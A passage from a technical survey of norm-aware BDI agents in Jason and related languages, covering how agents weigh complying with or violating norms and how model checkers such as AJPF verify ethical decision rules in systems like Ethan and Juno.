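A plan can add a belief with `+` and delete one with `-`, but these operators work on the agent's own notes (Boissier, 2023, *Multi-Agent Coordination*). If the railway told the agent about the ticket norm, `-norm(ticket)` does not delete the belief that came from the railway. The railway can withdraw it by sending an `untell` message.

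Numbers that come from sensors need more care. In reply to Karaduman (2024), Jomi Hübner, one of Jason's developers, suggested perceiving a degree of coldness as an argument and having a plan copy it into an annotation:

```
+temp(cold, U) <- +temp(cold)[mu(U)].
```

The alternative is to rewrite the Java function that turns perceptions into beliefs. The copied belief counts as the agent's own note, so it stays in the belief base when the reading changes, and the programmer has to delete it.

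*Extending BDI Agents to Model and Reason with Uncertainty* (Scannell, 2018) describes a version of AgentSpeak whose belief base represents uncertain beliefs directly. A context condition in this version can test whether one statement is more plausible than another. In Jason, the programmer would have to write that comparison as a rule.

### Missing norms, conflicting figures and late news

If a norm is missing from the belief base, the rule for `expected` gives no result. A plan that requires `E < 5` then becomes inapplicable, which is cautious, but a program that adds up the severities of all the norms it finds will count the missing one as 0. A norm with a severity but no probability has the same effect, because the rule requires both. A second rule could supply a default, such as treating the norm as certain to apply.

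The agent can store `~norm(ticket)` when it knows that the norm is not in force. When it believes neither `norm(ticket)` nor `~norm(ticket)`, it can ask. In Boissier's example, an agent about to leave home doesn't know whether it is raining, so it asks its mother and waits up to three seconds for an answer. The commuter's agent could likewise ask the railway whether the norm is in force.

Annotations work badly when two sources give different severities. Suppose the railway reports a severity of 10 and a friend reports 3. Jason's *Class BeliefBase* specifies that when an agent adds a belief it already holds, the new annotations join the old ones. The result is a single belief with both severities and both sources:

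```
norm(ticket)[severity(10), source(railway), severity(3), source(friend)].
```

Annotations form a set with no order, so nothing shows who gave which figure. A query that Jason (2024) documents, `?norm(ticket)[|All]`, returns the full list, but it can't restore the pairing. With severities as arguments, the agent keeps two separate beliefs, each with its own source. The programmer can then decide between them, for example with a rule that takes the higher figure:

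```
worst(N, S) :- norm(N, S, _) & not (norm(N, S2, _) & S2 > S).
```

The rule follows the pattern of one in Boissier's course that picks the most certain of several beliefs about an object's colour. It is therefore safer to write severities as arguments when they come from several agents, and as annotations when only the programmer sets them.

A belief may also change after the agent has chosen a plan. Jason tests the context condition only at the moment of choice. If the commuter's agent decides to ride without a ticket and then hears that inspectors are on the train, it carries on with its plan. The news does create an event, however, and the programmer can write a plan that responds to it:

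```
+inspectors(train) : .intend(goToWork)
   <- .drop_intention(goToWork); !goToWork.
```

This drops the journey and starts the choice again. It can't undo steps the agent has already taken, so if the agent is on the train by then, it needs a different response, such as getting off at the next stop.

If only the severity of a known norm changes, the event contains only the new severity annotation. A plan triggered by `+norm(N)[severity(S), applies(P)]` will not respond, because a trigger matches only events that have all its annotations.

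### Turning each norm into a goal

Alechina and colleagues, who designed N-2APL, considered it difficult to program norm-aware agents in conventional BDI languages, because those languages lack support for deliberating about norms. Winikoff and colleagues show how to do it in Jason without changing the interpreter. Their method has four steps:

1. Turn the norm into a goal with three plans: one that violates it, one that conforms to it and one for when it doesn't apply.
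2. Link the agent's ordinary plans to this goal at the point where the norm matters.
3. Give each plan a valuing, which is a description of the properties that bear on the choice, such as speed, cost or loss of reputation.
4. When the agent has to choose a plan, compare the valuings and allow only the best.

The program below adapts their ticket example, with readable labels for the plans:

```
+!goToWork : distance(near) & best(work, walk) <- !walk.
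+!goToWork : best(work, rideshare)             <- !rideShare.
+!goToWork : have(car) & best(work, drive)     <- !drive.
+!goToWork : best(work, train)
   <- !norm1; !goto(station); !board(train);
      !wait(arrived); !disembark.
```

+!norm1 : passenger & best(ticket, violate)    <- true.
+!norm1 : passenger & best(ticket, conform)    <- !buy_ticket.
+!norm1 : not passenger & best(ticket, exempt) <- true.
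```

The link is the subgoal `!norm1` at the start of the train plan. Its position depends on when the agent can comply. If the railway sells tickets online, the link can come before the walk to the station, but if it sells them only at the station, the link has to come later. A later link lets the agent decide with more recent beliefs, but by then it may be too late to take the car.

Winikoff and colleagues also show how to add the link without touching the train plan. Jason can signal that the agent is about to pursue a goal, and a separate plan can then suspend the journey, deal with the norm and resume. (As printed, that plan waits for a goal called `do(goto(station))`, while the train plan posts `goto(station)`, so the names need to match.)

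A prohibition reverses the pattern. If passengers must not make phone calls, the programmer replaces every call in the agent's plans with the norm's goal. The violating plan then makes the call and the conforming plan does nothing. The third plan, for when the norm doesn't apply, also makes the call.

### How the agent picks the best plan

The valuings are beliefs. A ticket costs 1 unit, which the program marks as a public-good cost because it supports a public service, and the anticipated fine costs 1.5:

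```
v(violate, [cost(1.5), reputation_loss]).
v(conform, [pgcost(1)]).
v(exempt,  []).
```

Driving costs 2 and sharing a ride costs 3. The train plan takes on the valuings of the norm's plans through the link, so the agent considers the ticket and the fine before it leaves home.

A plan is best if the agent prefers no other applicable plan for the same goal. In Jason this takes one rule, along with beliefs that list each plan's goal, label and context condition so that the rule can inspect them:

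```
best(G, P) :- plan(G, P, C) & C & v(P, V) &
   not (plan(G, P2, C2) & P2 \== P & C2 & v(P2, V2) & pref(V2, V)).
```

The rule requires every plan to have a valuing. If the programmer leaves out the empty valuing for `exempt`, that plan can never be best, and an exempt traveller's agent will have no applicable plan for the norm.

The programmer also defines `pref`, which states when the agent prefers one valuing to another. In the example, the agent prefers faster options, and between equally fast ones it prefers the cheaper. An agent that values sustainability counts sustainable options as one step faster, which puts the train level with a car. The program multiplies public-good costs by a factor, a_v, which is below 1 for an agent that values such spending and 1 or more for one that doesn't. Winikoff and colleagues report these results for a long journey:

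| Values sustainability | Circumstances | a_v | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | has a car | any | drives |
| No | has no car | any | shares a ride |
| Yes | the norm doesn't apply | any | takes the train without needing a ticket |
| Yes | has no car | 0.5 | buys a ticket and takes the train |
| Yes | has no car | 2 | takes the train without a ticket |
| Yes | has a car, and driving costs less than a ticket or the fine | 1 | drives |

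In the fourth row, the ticket has an adjusted cost of 0.5, which is less than the fine of 1.5. In the fifth, its adjusted cost is 2, so the agent knowingly breaks the norm. In the last row, the norm makes the agent drive instead of taking the train.

An agent that treats the ticket like any other expense (a_v = 1) still buys one. An agent rides without a ticket only if its a_v is above 1.5, so it must dislike paying for public transport, not just fail to value it.

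The first two rows show that the example is also a lexicographic rule that ranks speed above cost. An agent that doesn't value sustainability never takes the train when a car or shared ride is available, however much it costs, so neither the ticket nor the fine affects its choice.

The program records the loss of reputation, but the printed preference rules compare only speed and cost, so it doesn't affect the choice. They don't consider how wrong fare dodging is either. A programmer could add a valuing for this and compare it first:

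```
pref(A, B) :- gravity(A, GA) & gravity(B, GB) & GA < GB.
```

The rules for speed and cost would then have to apply only when the gravities are equal. Otherwise the agent could prefer plan A to plan B because A is less wrong, and B to A because B is faster. Winikoff and colleagues forbid such circular preferences. If A and B were the only applicable plans, neither would be best, and the goal would fail.

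Preferences don't have to be numerical or rank every pair of options. If two plans are both best, Jason's ordinary plan selection decides between them.

### Combining the fine with the chance of being caught

The figure of 1.5 is the fine as the agent perceives it. Winikoff and colleagues describe this as the actual fine "combined in some way" with the estimated chance of being fined. They avoid the word "multiplied" because people tend not to weigh risks by multiplying outcomes by probabilities.

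If a ticket costs €3, a perceived fine of 1.5 tickets is €4.50. Multiplying an actual fine of €60 by the chance of inspection gives €4.50 only if inspectors check 7.5% of trips. A nervous passenger might well behave as though they did, even if they checked only 5%.

This is a good reason not to multiply when the agent simulates a person, but a weaker one when it buys tickets for a user, who may prefer it to calculate the risk correctly. In either case, the programmer has to combine the fine and the chance of being fined, and enter the result by hand. If the railway doubles its inspections, the agent cannot update the 1.5. Storing the fine and the chance as separate beliefs, with a rule to combine them, would solve this and also make the programmer's assumption visible.

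### Comparison with earlier systems

Winikoff and colleagues compare their method with earlier work on four features:

| System | Adds steps to comply | Can choose to violate | Norms affect plan choice | Works on an unmodified platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meneguzzi and Luck's plan suppression | no | no | only by suppressing plans | no |
| N-2APL | no | yes | no | no |
| N-Jason | no | yes | yes | no |
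| NBDI | no | yes | yes | no |
| ν-BDI | no | yes | yes | no |
| JaCaMo | no | yes | no | no |
| Social commitments in BDI languages | no | no | yes | yes |
| The 2026 method | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The first column seems harsh on some of these systems. An N-2APL agent buys its ticket through a separate plan rather than as a step in the journey, but it still does something extra to comply. The last column shows the clearest advantage of the 2026 method. Its basic version needs none of Jason's extensions, so programmers can use it in other BDI languages.

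Winikoff and colleagues also argue that norms are easy to change. In one variation, some passengers may buy cheaper tickets if they carry a concession card. The new norm has four plans, because passengers can break it either by travelling with no ticket or by travelling with a concession ticket but no card. The second violation has a lower anticipated fine, since inspectors may be more lenient. The programmer adds these plans, extends the link and excludes concession travellers from the definition of `passenger`, but doesn't edit the rest of the program.

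In another variation, the agent violates a norm after a plan fails. The norm allows it to work from home at most three days a week. Having reached that limit, the agent sets off for the office, but the journey fails and it is now running late for a meeting. Being on time matters more to it than keeping to the limit, so it works from home.

These examples show that the method can produce the intended behaviour in small scenarios, but not how it performs in a large program. Winikoff and colleagues left measuring the run-time overhead to future work. The overhead may matter because the `best` rule can compare each plan with every other plan for the same goal, which means up to 12 comparisons for four plans and up to 380 for twenty.

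How to handle prohibitions on states remains unsolved, so an agent still can't foresee that a delayed train will leave it without a valid ticket. The programmer also has to find the right place for each link by hand. Automating this would require a description of what every action does, and Winikoff and colleagues doubt the benefit would justify the work.

Finally, the agent can't take on a norm that its programmer didn't foresee. A Jason agent can add plans while it is running, including plans sent by another agent, so the railway could in principle send the plans for a new norm. But someone would still have to write those plans and decide where to link them.

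### Changing the interpreter in N-Jason

New norms are the main reason for N-Jason, which Lee, Padget and colleagues (2014), in *N-Jason*, built by modifying the interpreter. An outside institution sends the agent an obligation such as `obl(at(0,0), 115, 100)`, which means that the agent must be at position (0,0) by time 115. The last term stands for the violation. N-Jason reads it as the gravity of the violation and uses it as the obligation's priority. The interpreter then does three things that ordinary Jason doesn't:

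1. If the agent has no plan for the obligation itself, the interpreter extracts the required act, here `at(0,0)`, and checks whether the agent has a plan for that.
2. It selects such a plan if the plan's context condition succeeds.
3. It schedules the plan among the agent's other intentions by priority and deadline, much as N-2APL does, except that plans run one at a time.

Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that serves beer in a pub. At time 100 it has three orders, each of which takes 10 units of time:

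| Customer at | Deadline | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| (2,3) | 130 | 20 |
| (1,1) | 115 | 10 |
| (3,3) | 130 | 10 |

The example seems to apply the algorithm incorrectly. The robot drops the second order as infeasible and serves the other two. But the algorithm sorts accepted intentions by deadline, which would let the robot finish the second order at 110, the first at 120 and the third at 130, all on time.

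While the robot is serving its first customer, a fire alarm goes off and the institution sends the obligation above, with the exit at (0,0). The robot's program contains nothing about fires, but it has a plan that takes 5 units for moving to any position. Because the obligation has a higher priority and an earlier deadline than the remaining order, the robot goes to the exit first. Agents written without norms in mind can therefore follow new ones without reprogramming.

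The matching is literal, though. If the institution had called the required act `leave(building)`, the robot would have ignored it, even though it could walk to the exit. The agent also accepts whatever priority the issuer gives a norm, so an institution that gave every rule a priority of 100 would override most of the agent's own goals.

Researchers disagree about whether an N-Jason agent can decide to violate a norm. Winikoff and colleagues say it can. Pérez, Argente and colleagues (2022), in *Introducing norms in the reasoning cycle of emotional aware Jason agents*, object that N-Jason considers only priorities and deadlines, not the consequences of a violation. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't let a programmer write rules for deliberate misbehaviour. An N-Jason agent can drop an obligation when more important work fills its time, but it can't weigh the penalty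 for violating a norm against the burden of complying, such as a fine against the price of a ticket.

Modifying the interpreter also creates work later. N-Jason's prototype extends Jason 1.3.6, and Jason reached version 3.3 in 2024, so using N-Jason with the newer version would require adapting it. However, Jason's designers meant programmers to replace some of the interpreter's functions, such as those for choosing plans and intentions, so there is no sharp line between a modified interpreter and an unmodified one. N-Jason replaces such functions but also adds new stages to the reasoning cycle. Lee and colleagues did not measure N-Jason's performance.

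### Adding emotions to the decision

Pérez and colleagues modify Jason for a different purpose, which is to simulate people more realistically. Their norms include a relevance score, the roles of those whom compliance affects emotionally, and an estimate of how complying will change the agent's own mood. When a norm arrives, the agent creates two plans, one that complies and one that doesn't, much like those that Winikoff and colleagues have the programmer write. It then scores both and takes the higher:

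```
comply = (1 − rebelliousness) × % affected × (mood now − mood after) + relevance
break  = rebelliousness × (100 − % affected) × (mood now + mood after) − relevance
```

In their demonstration, a university requires professors to wear face masks in classrooms. A conformist professor complies and a rebellious one refuses. Students respond with approval or disapproval, which changes the professors' moods and raises the norm's relevance, until the rebel complies too. There is no rule outdoors, but the students prefer professors without masks there. After enough disapproval, the conformist edits its own plan for leaving the classroom to include taking off the mask.

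The printed formulas don't produce the rebel's initial refusal. The norm has a relevance of 50 and affects everyone, so the percentage is 100 and the score for breaking it is always −50. If mood is a single number that starts at 0 and rises to 0.5 with compliance, the score for complying is 50 times the professor's rebelliousness, which is never negative. Both professors would therefore put on their masks at once, and the rebel would have the higher score for doing so. The demonstration presumably used different formulas or values.

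Relevance is also a poor substitute for severity. It rises when other agents react to the norm and, unless the norm has a set end date, fades when they don't. Once it falls below a threshold, the agent ignores the norm. This may simulate attitudes to face masks realistically, but an agent designed this way could ignore a rule about evacuating a building because there had been no fire for years.

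## Proving that the agent follows its ethical policy

The evidence that most norm-aware agents behave correctly is a few worked examples or simulation runs, which cover only the cases someone thought to try. An unmanned aircraft needs stronger evidence, because a regulator has to certify it before it can fly in the same airspace as people. Dennis and colleagues designed Ethan with certification in mind, and built it on Gwendolen partly because a tool already existed for checking every possible run of a Gwendolen program.

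### Checking every run

The tool is a model checker called AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder). It runs the agent inside a modified Java virtual machine, which can stop the program, return it to an earlier state and let it continue differently. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) notes two benefits. AJPF checks the code the agent will actually run, and it does so in advance, so the check doesn't slow the agent down.

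Dennis illustrates the idea with a robot that has two rules: stop if you believe there is an obstacle, and follow a path if you believe there is one. Sensor data reaches the agent as beliefs, so only four situations matter (obstacle or no obstacle, path or no path). The model checker works through them like this:

1. It runs the reasoning cycle until the agent takes in new beliefs.
2. It supplies one possible combination of beliefs and lets the agent continue, checking the property in every state.
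3. When the run ends or reaches a state that it has already examined, it goes back to the last point where beliefs came in and supplies a different combination.
4. It stops when no combinations are left, or when it finds a run that breaks the property. It then reports that run as a counter-example.

The property for this robot might be:

```
□( B(obstacle) → ♦ D(stop) )
```

The square means "always", the diamond "eventually", B "the agent believes" and D "the agent attempts the action". If the programmer put the path rule first and the agent uses the first rule that applies, the robot behaves correctly in three of the four situations, but follows the path when there is also an obstacle. The model checker will find that case, which a tester could easily miss.

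The formula requires less than it seems to. "Eventually" sets no deadline. D means only that the agent attempts an action, so a robot whose brakes have failed can still satisfy the formula.

### Ethan and the intruder

In Ethan's intruder scenario, the aircraft has already turned right, as the Rules of the Air require, and the planner has produced three more plans: turning left, returning to base and making an emergency landing. When checking the agent, Dennis and colleagues let the intruder appear or disappear at any point, so any plan might succeed or fail.

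AJPF's property language had no terms for ethics, so they made Ethan store extra beliefs. These recorded which plans were applicable, which ones the agent had already tried for its current goal, which concerns each plan violated, and which concerns the selected plan violated. Additional rules let the agent derive `others_violate(L)`, which means that every untried plan violates at least one concern in the list L. There was one property for each concern, given here with readable names:

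```
□( B concern(turn_right) → B others_violate([turn_right, 500_feet, objects, aircraft]) )
□( B concern(500_feet)   → B others_violate([500_feet, objects, aircraft]) )
□( B concern(objects)    → B others_violate([objects, aircraft]) )
□( B concern(aircraft)   → B others_violate([aircraft]) )
```

The third line, for example, means that whenever the agent believes its plan risks hitting something on the ground, it also believes that every untried plan risks hitting either something on the ground or an aircraft. AJPF proved each property in 21 to 25 seconds on a desktop computer in 2013, after exploring 54 states.

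The four properties guarantee that the agent doesn't risk a grave violation while an untried plan risks only lesser ones, but they don't guarantee that it follows Ethan's whole policy. An agent that tried the emergency landing before returning to base would satisfy all four, because both plans risk hitting an aircraft. Under Ethan's rule, the agent should try returning to base first because the landing risks two additional lesser violations, but the four properties don't take the number of violations into account. Dennis and colleagues say that further properties of the same kind can establish that the agent always makes the most ethical choice, and a regulator should ask for those too.

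They also considered it undesirable to add beliefs only for verification, since these could affect how the program runs. They left the alternative, extending AJPF's property language, for later, along with the question of how the method scales.

The 2016 article on Ethan reports a proof that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan, "to the best of its beliefs". Dennis describes two other variations the team made to the aircraft example. In one, the plans had no content, and AJPF tried every combination of concerns that they might violate. This tests the rule better than any single scenario because it doesn't depend on which plans a designer imagined.

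In the other, the plans and their consequences stayed fixed, but AJPF varied which plans were available. *Specifying Agent Ethics* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes this case, in which an aircraft making an emergency landing has up to four options: an empty field, an empty road, a field with power lines and a field with people. AJPF confirmed that the aircraft lands on the road only if no empty field is available. It could not have confirmed a preference for the road over the power lines, because this version of the policy ranks them equally.

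### The robot and the hole

Ethan relied on labels that a programmer had attached to the plans, whereas a robot with a consequence engine works out the consequences itself. Alan Winfield's group tested one such robot with other small wheeled robots, which played people walking towards a hole and could be diverted if the rescuing robot got in their way. It always saved the person when only one was in danger, but with two in danger it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in only 9%.

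In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rebuilt the engine in a form that AJPF could check. Their engine simulates every available action and keeps those with the least severe outcomes for humans. It then narrows these to the ones with the least severe outcomes for the robot. The robot takes whichever remaining action brings it closest to its goal.

AJPF first checked the whole robot on a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle. At each step, each of two people had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. AJPF proved that the robot always reaches its goal. AJPF could not prove that nobody falls in, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and a person. But it did prove, for each person, that if the robot believes that the person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that they have fallen in.

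This was more than Dennis and colleagues expected, because a robot with two people in danger should sometimes have to abandon one. The robot's first move always took it to a far corner of the grid, and whenever both people were in danger, the hole blocked its way to the second. In those cases, the property held for the second person because the robot had no safe path to them, not because it rescued them. When the researchers exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, they found that the first person never fell in and the second fell in with a probability of 0.71875. The proof was correct, but on its own it would have been misleading about the robot's safety.

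AJPF then checked the engine separately from any particular surroundings. The check covered four abstract actions, each with any combination of four outcomes: a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision and the robot in a collision. There are 16 combinations per action and 65,536 cases across all four actions. AJPF proved that the engine selects an action that puts a human in the hole only if every other action does too, and selects one that puts the robot in the hole only if every alternative does the same or harms a human.

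This second result is more useful because it holds wherever the robot works, provided that its predictions are right. But the engine looks only one action ahead, so it can choose a harmless move that leaves the robot with only harmful ones, and the proof does not rule this out.

### From two tasks to three

Both checks used programs written for the purpose. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues wanted to check the program that controls a real robot. They wrote its ethical decision module with a BDI library for Python, a language that roboticists already use, and built software that converts the module into a form AJPF can check.

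The module chooses between tasks using Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which Bremner and colleagues picked for their familiarity without recommending them. It first compares how close each task would let a human come to danger. If that doesn't decide between them, it compares how well the tasks fulfil a human's order, and after that how much danger they pose to the robot. In demonstrations with two humanoid NAO robots, one played a human walking towards a dangerous object, and the other intercepted the "human" even when it had to put off following an order.

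For the proof, AJPF checked one property for each law, covering every way the tasks could compare with one another. The second property, for instance, was that if the robot picks a task that fulfils the human's order less well than another task would, the other task would have put the human in more danger.

| Check | States | Time per property |
|---|---|---|
| Ethan's intruder scenario | 54 | 21–25 seconds |
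| Ethical layer choosing between two tasks | 1,192 | 43–52 seconds |
| Ethical layer choosing between three tasks | 1,708,076 | 64–76 hours |

Adding one task multiplied the number of states by more than 1,400. For any pair of tasks, each of the three laws may favour the first, the second or neither, which gives 27 possibilities. Three tasks form three pairs, so these comparisons alone give 27³ = 19,683 possibilities.

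Even the result for three tasks needed extra assumptions. Bremner and colleagues stopped their first attempt after a week. They also tried to prove that the robot always ends up choosing a task, but AJPF quickly found a counter-example. AJPF had been supplying impossible comparisons, such as task 1 being safer than task 2, task 2 safer than task 3, and task 3 safer than task 1. No task is then best, so the robot chooses none. Real distances can't produce such a cycle, so Bremner and colleagues excluded these cases, and all the proofs then succeeded. They point to a method for checking such assumptions by monitoring the robot in use and detecting when its surroundings no longer match them.

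They argue that three tasks are enough for the proof because the ethical layer generates three of its own when a human is in danger. In their rescue demonstrations, however, the robot chose among five tasks: those three and the two it was already considering. The result probably extends to five because the module compares tasks in pairs, but this needs a separate argument.

### Larger programs and uncertain beliefs

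One way to handle bigger programs is to build the model in AJPF and check it with another tool, which may be faster and can accept other kinds of property. *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification* (Dennis, Fisher and Webster) exports models to PRISM and to SPIN, a general-purpose model checker. Another way is to do part of the verification while the agent is running. *Quantitative Operational Monitoring* (Farrell, Ferrando and Xu, 2025) combines live data with probabilistic verification to assess each decision as the agent makes it. This suits BDI agents, which choose their plans as they go, but it does not guarantee before take-off that the agent will follow its policy.

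Archibald, Calder and colleagues point out in *Probabilistic BDI Agents* that most verification of BDI agents gives yes-or-no answers. They add probabilities to the BDI language CAN to calculate, for example, how likely an agent is to complete an intention. In *Quantitative Verification and Strategy Synthesis for BDI Agents*, they work out which choices make success most likely. A designer could use the same approach to calculate how likely an agent is to violate a norm.

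These probabilities concern the outcomes of the agent's actions. An agent that is only 72% sure that a norm applies also has probabilities in its beliefs, and these are harder to handle. In *On the Verification of Belief Programs*, Liu and Lakemeyer (2022) study programs with unreliable sensors and actions, whose tests refer to the agent's degrees of belief. They find that verification is decidable in some cases and undecidable in others, where no procedure can give the right answer for every program. A designer who wants both graded beliefs and a proof may therefore have to restrict what the agent's program can do.

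*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) takes a more practical approach, although its agents are not BDI agents. They do tasks such as operating a computer's command line, and must follow policies such as not leaking sensitive files. The method calculates the highest possible probability that an action violates the policy, given facts that are themselves only probable. The paper criticises systems that first use a threshold to turn each probable fact into a yes or no. If several messages are each fairly unlikely to mention a confidential client, each one passes the threshold, even though the chance that at least one mentions a confidential client may be high. Ethical agents that use thresholds have the same problem when they take many small risks.

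Other recent work extends the range of ethical rules that verification can cover. Drechsler and Plump describe a method by Ghosh and Smith that classifies actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and allows for changing contexts and several agents. Its case study is an unmanned aircraft. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) uses Petri nets, a mathematical notation for processes, to check models that make ethical decisions based on risk.

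### The smart home that would not evacuate

A program can apply its ethical theory perfectly and still do something terrible. Dennis and Fisher came across an example while developing Juno, the BDI agent that contains a separate ethical reasoner. They wanted a smart home to turn on the lights and evacuate people if a fire broke out after dark. The model, slightly simplified, was this:

```
Mechanisms:
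  lights_on           if  turn_lights_on
  people_can_see      if  lights_on or daylight
  people_leave_house  if  evacuation_attempt and people_can_see
  people_are_safe     if  people_leave_house or no danger_in_house

Utilities:
  lights_on = −1        people_are_safe = 10
```

The −1 stands for the electricity that the lights use. This version of Juno followed the principle of double effect, an idea from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. The program permits an action only if it meets five conditions:

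1. The action is not bad in itself.
2. None of its intended consequences is bad.
3. At least one intended consequence is good.
4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one.
5. The good consequences outweigh the bad ones overall.

To test the fourth condition, the program checks whether the good consequence would still have happened without the bad one. The house has four options:

| Option | Can people see? | Are they safe? | Total utility | Why the house rejects it |
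|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | no | no | 0 | total is not positive |
| Turn on the lights | yes | no | −1 | total is not positive |
| Attempt an evacuation | no | no | 0 | total is not positive |
| Do both | yes | yes | 9 | a bad means to a good end |

If the lights were off, people couldn't see to leave and wouldn't be safe. Having the lights on is therefore a means to their safety, and its utility of −1 makes it a bad means. The house therefore rejects the only option that would save anyone. When no action is permissible, Juno does nothing by default.

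Dennis and Fisher say that the original Juno researchers could not agree on how to resolve this. They now lean towards treating electricity use as a separate consequence of having the lights on. The lights would then have a utility of 0, and using electricity would not be a means to anything. A quicker fix would be to set the utility of light to 0 during a fire, as Juno already does with the small negative utility of leaving the house. The fault would remain, though, whenever anyone needed a light for another good purpose.

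The printed example is only a few lines long, but it has further faults. It lists having the lights on as an intended consequence of turning them on, which also breaks the second condition. For an evacuation, the only intended consequence it lists is that people leave the house. Leaving has no utility of its own, so the third condition fails even in daylight. A working model would also have to list people's safety as an intended consequence.

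Model checking can expose such faults because it does not depend on anyone suspecting them. The property for Juno was:

```
□( B(fire) → ♦ D(evacuate) )
```

AJPF tries every combination of contexts, such as day, night, fire and noisy children, and every sequence in which they can change. A designer who tested a fire only in daylight would miss the conflict over the lights, but AJPF would return a fire at night as a counter-example. AJPF proved the property for the utilitarian and Kantian versions of Juno. The Kantian reasoner can only veto actions, so the Kantian version uses the utilitarian reasoner to choose among the rest, and the proof covers both reasoners together.

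Even this property would miss some failures. A house that sounded the alarm but left the lights off would satisfy the property, because the house would have attempted an evacuation. The designer needs a second property requiring the house to make sure people can see.

### What a proof assumes

A proof can show that an agent acts for the right reasons, given its beliefs. Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can show that an agent in an unpredictable world always does the right thing. If Ethan's sensors miss an intruder, the agent has no reason to avoid it, but every proof about its choices remains valid.

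The labels on plans must also be correct. Ethan's four properties refer to these labels, so they hold even if the planner has missed a risk, as it arguably did with the left turn. They also hold trivially while the agent follows its ordinary plans, which have no labels.

The policy itself may also contain mistakes. The printed program for the brake failure has its ranks reversed. AJPF could still prove that the agent always picks the least unethical plan by those ranks, even though that plan would be to head for the manned aircraft. Checking a specific scenario, with the right answer decided beforehand, would reveal the mistake.

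Finally, the property has to express what its author means. Two of the three formulas that Bremner and colleagues print don't match their explanations. The first reverses its two tasks, so it forbids the robot to pick a task *because* it is safer for the human. The third swaps danger to the human with danger to the robot. The explanations are right, and AJPF presumably checked formulas that matched them. But anyone relying on a proof should read the formula the tool actually checked. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* suggests translating properties into ordinary language so that people without training in logic can compare them with what they wanted. The translation would have to start from the formula itself to reveal errors like these.

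### Correctness when people disagree

Dennis and Fisher ask what it would mean to verify an ethical agent when people disagree about what is right. In the best-known trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. People don't generally agree on how to resolve many such problems, and small changes to the story can change their answers. A designer therefore can't simply specify the correct output for every input.

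Dennis and Fisher argue that an agent needs further proof even if the people affected have supplied its values and priorities and signed off the result. This contradicts a common view that such an agent is correct by construction. Their example is the smart home, whose rules about light, sight and safety look like common sense. Many people would have approved these rules without noticing that the house would not evacuate people. The argument seems right, and it doesn't depend on any moral disagreement, since nobody wanted that result.

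They propose two kinds of property instead. The first concerns whether the agent applies its ethical theory correctly, which often means that it always chooses the least bad option by the theory's standard. The proofs about Ethan's abstract plans and Bremner and colleagues' robot are of this kind. The second concerns whether the agent has the right rules, and uses scenarios where people have settled the right answer in advance, such as evacuating during a fire or landing in an empty field rather than on a road. The two roughly match the engineering distinction between verification (checking whether a system meets its specification) and validation (checking whether the specification is right).

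Each kind of check catches errors the other misses. An agent with the reversed ranks would pass the first and fail the second, while an agent that applied its rule wrongly only in rare combinations might pass every scenario anyone thought of. Neither kind settles a real dilemma. Two aircraft could behave identically in every scenario on which people agree and still make opposite choices between hitting one person and hitting five. Someone has to make that choice when writing the policy, and the Juno paper's ethics statement raises the question of who is consulted about such choices and who is left out.

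Dennis and Fisher also consider agents that learn their users' values over time, which nobody can approve in advance. They suggest that such an agent store what it learns as explicit rules, recheck itself against standard scenarios whenever the rules change, and flag any user preferences that seem contrary to standard ethics. If a check took three days, as it did for the robot with three tasks, the agent would have to keep using its old rules until the check finished.
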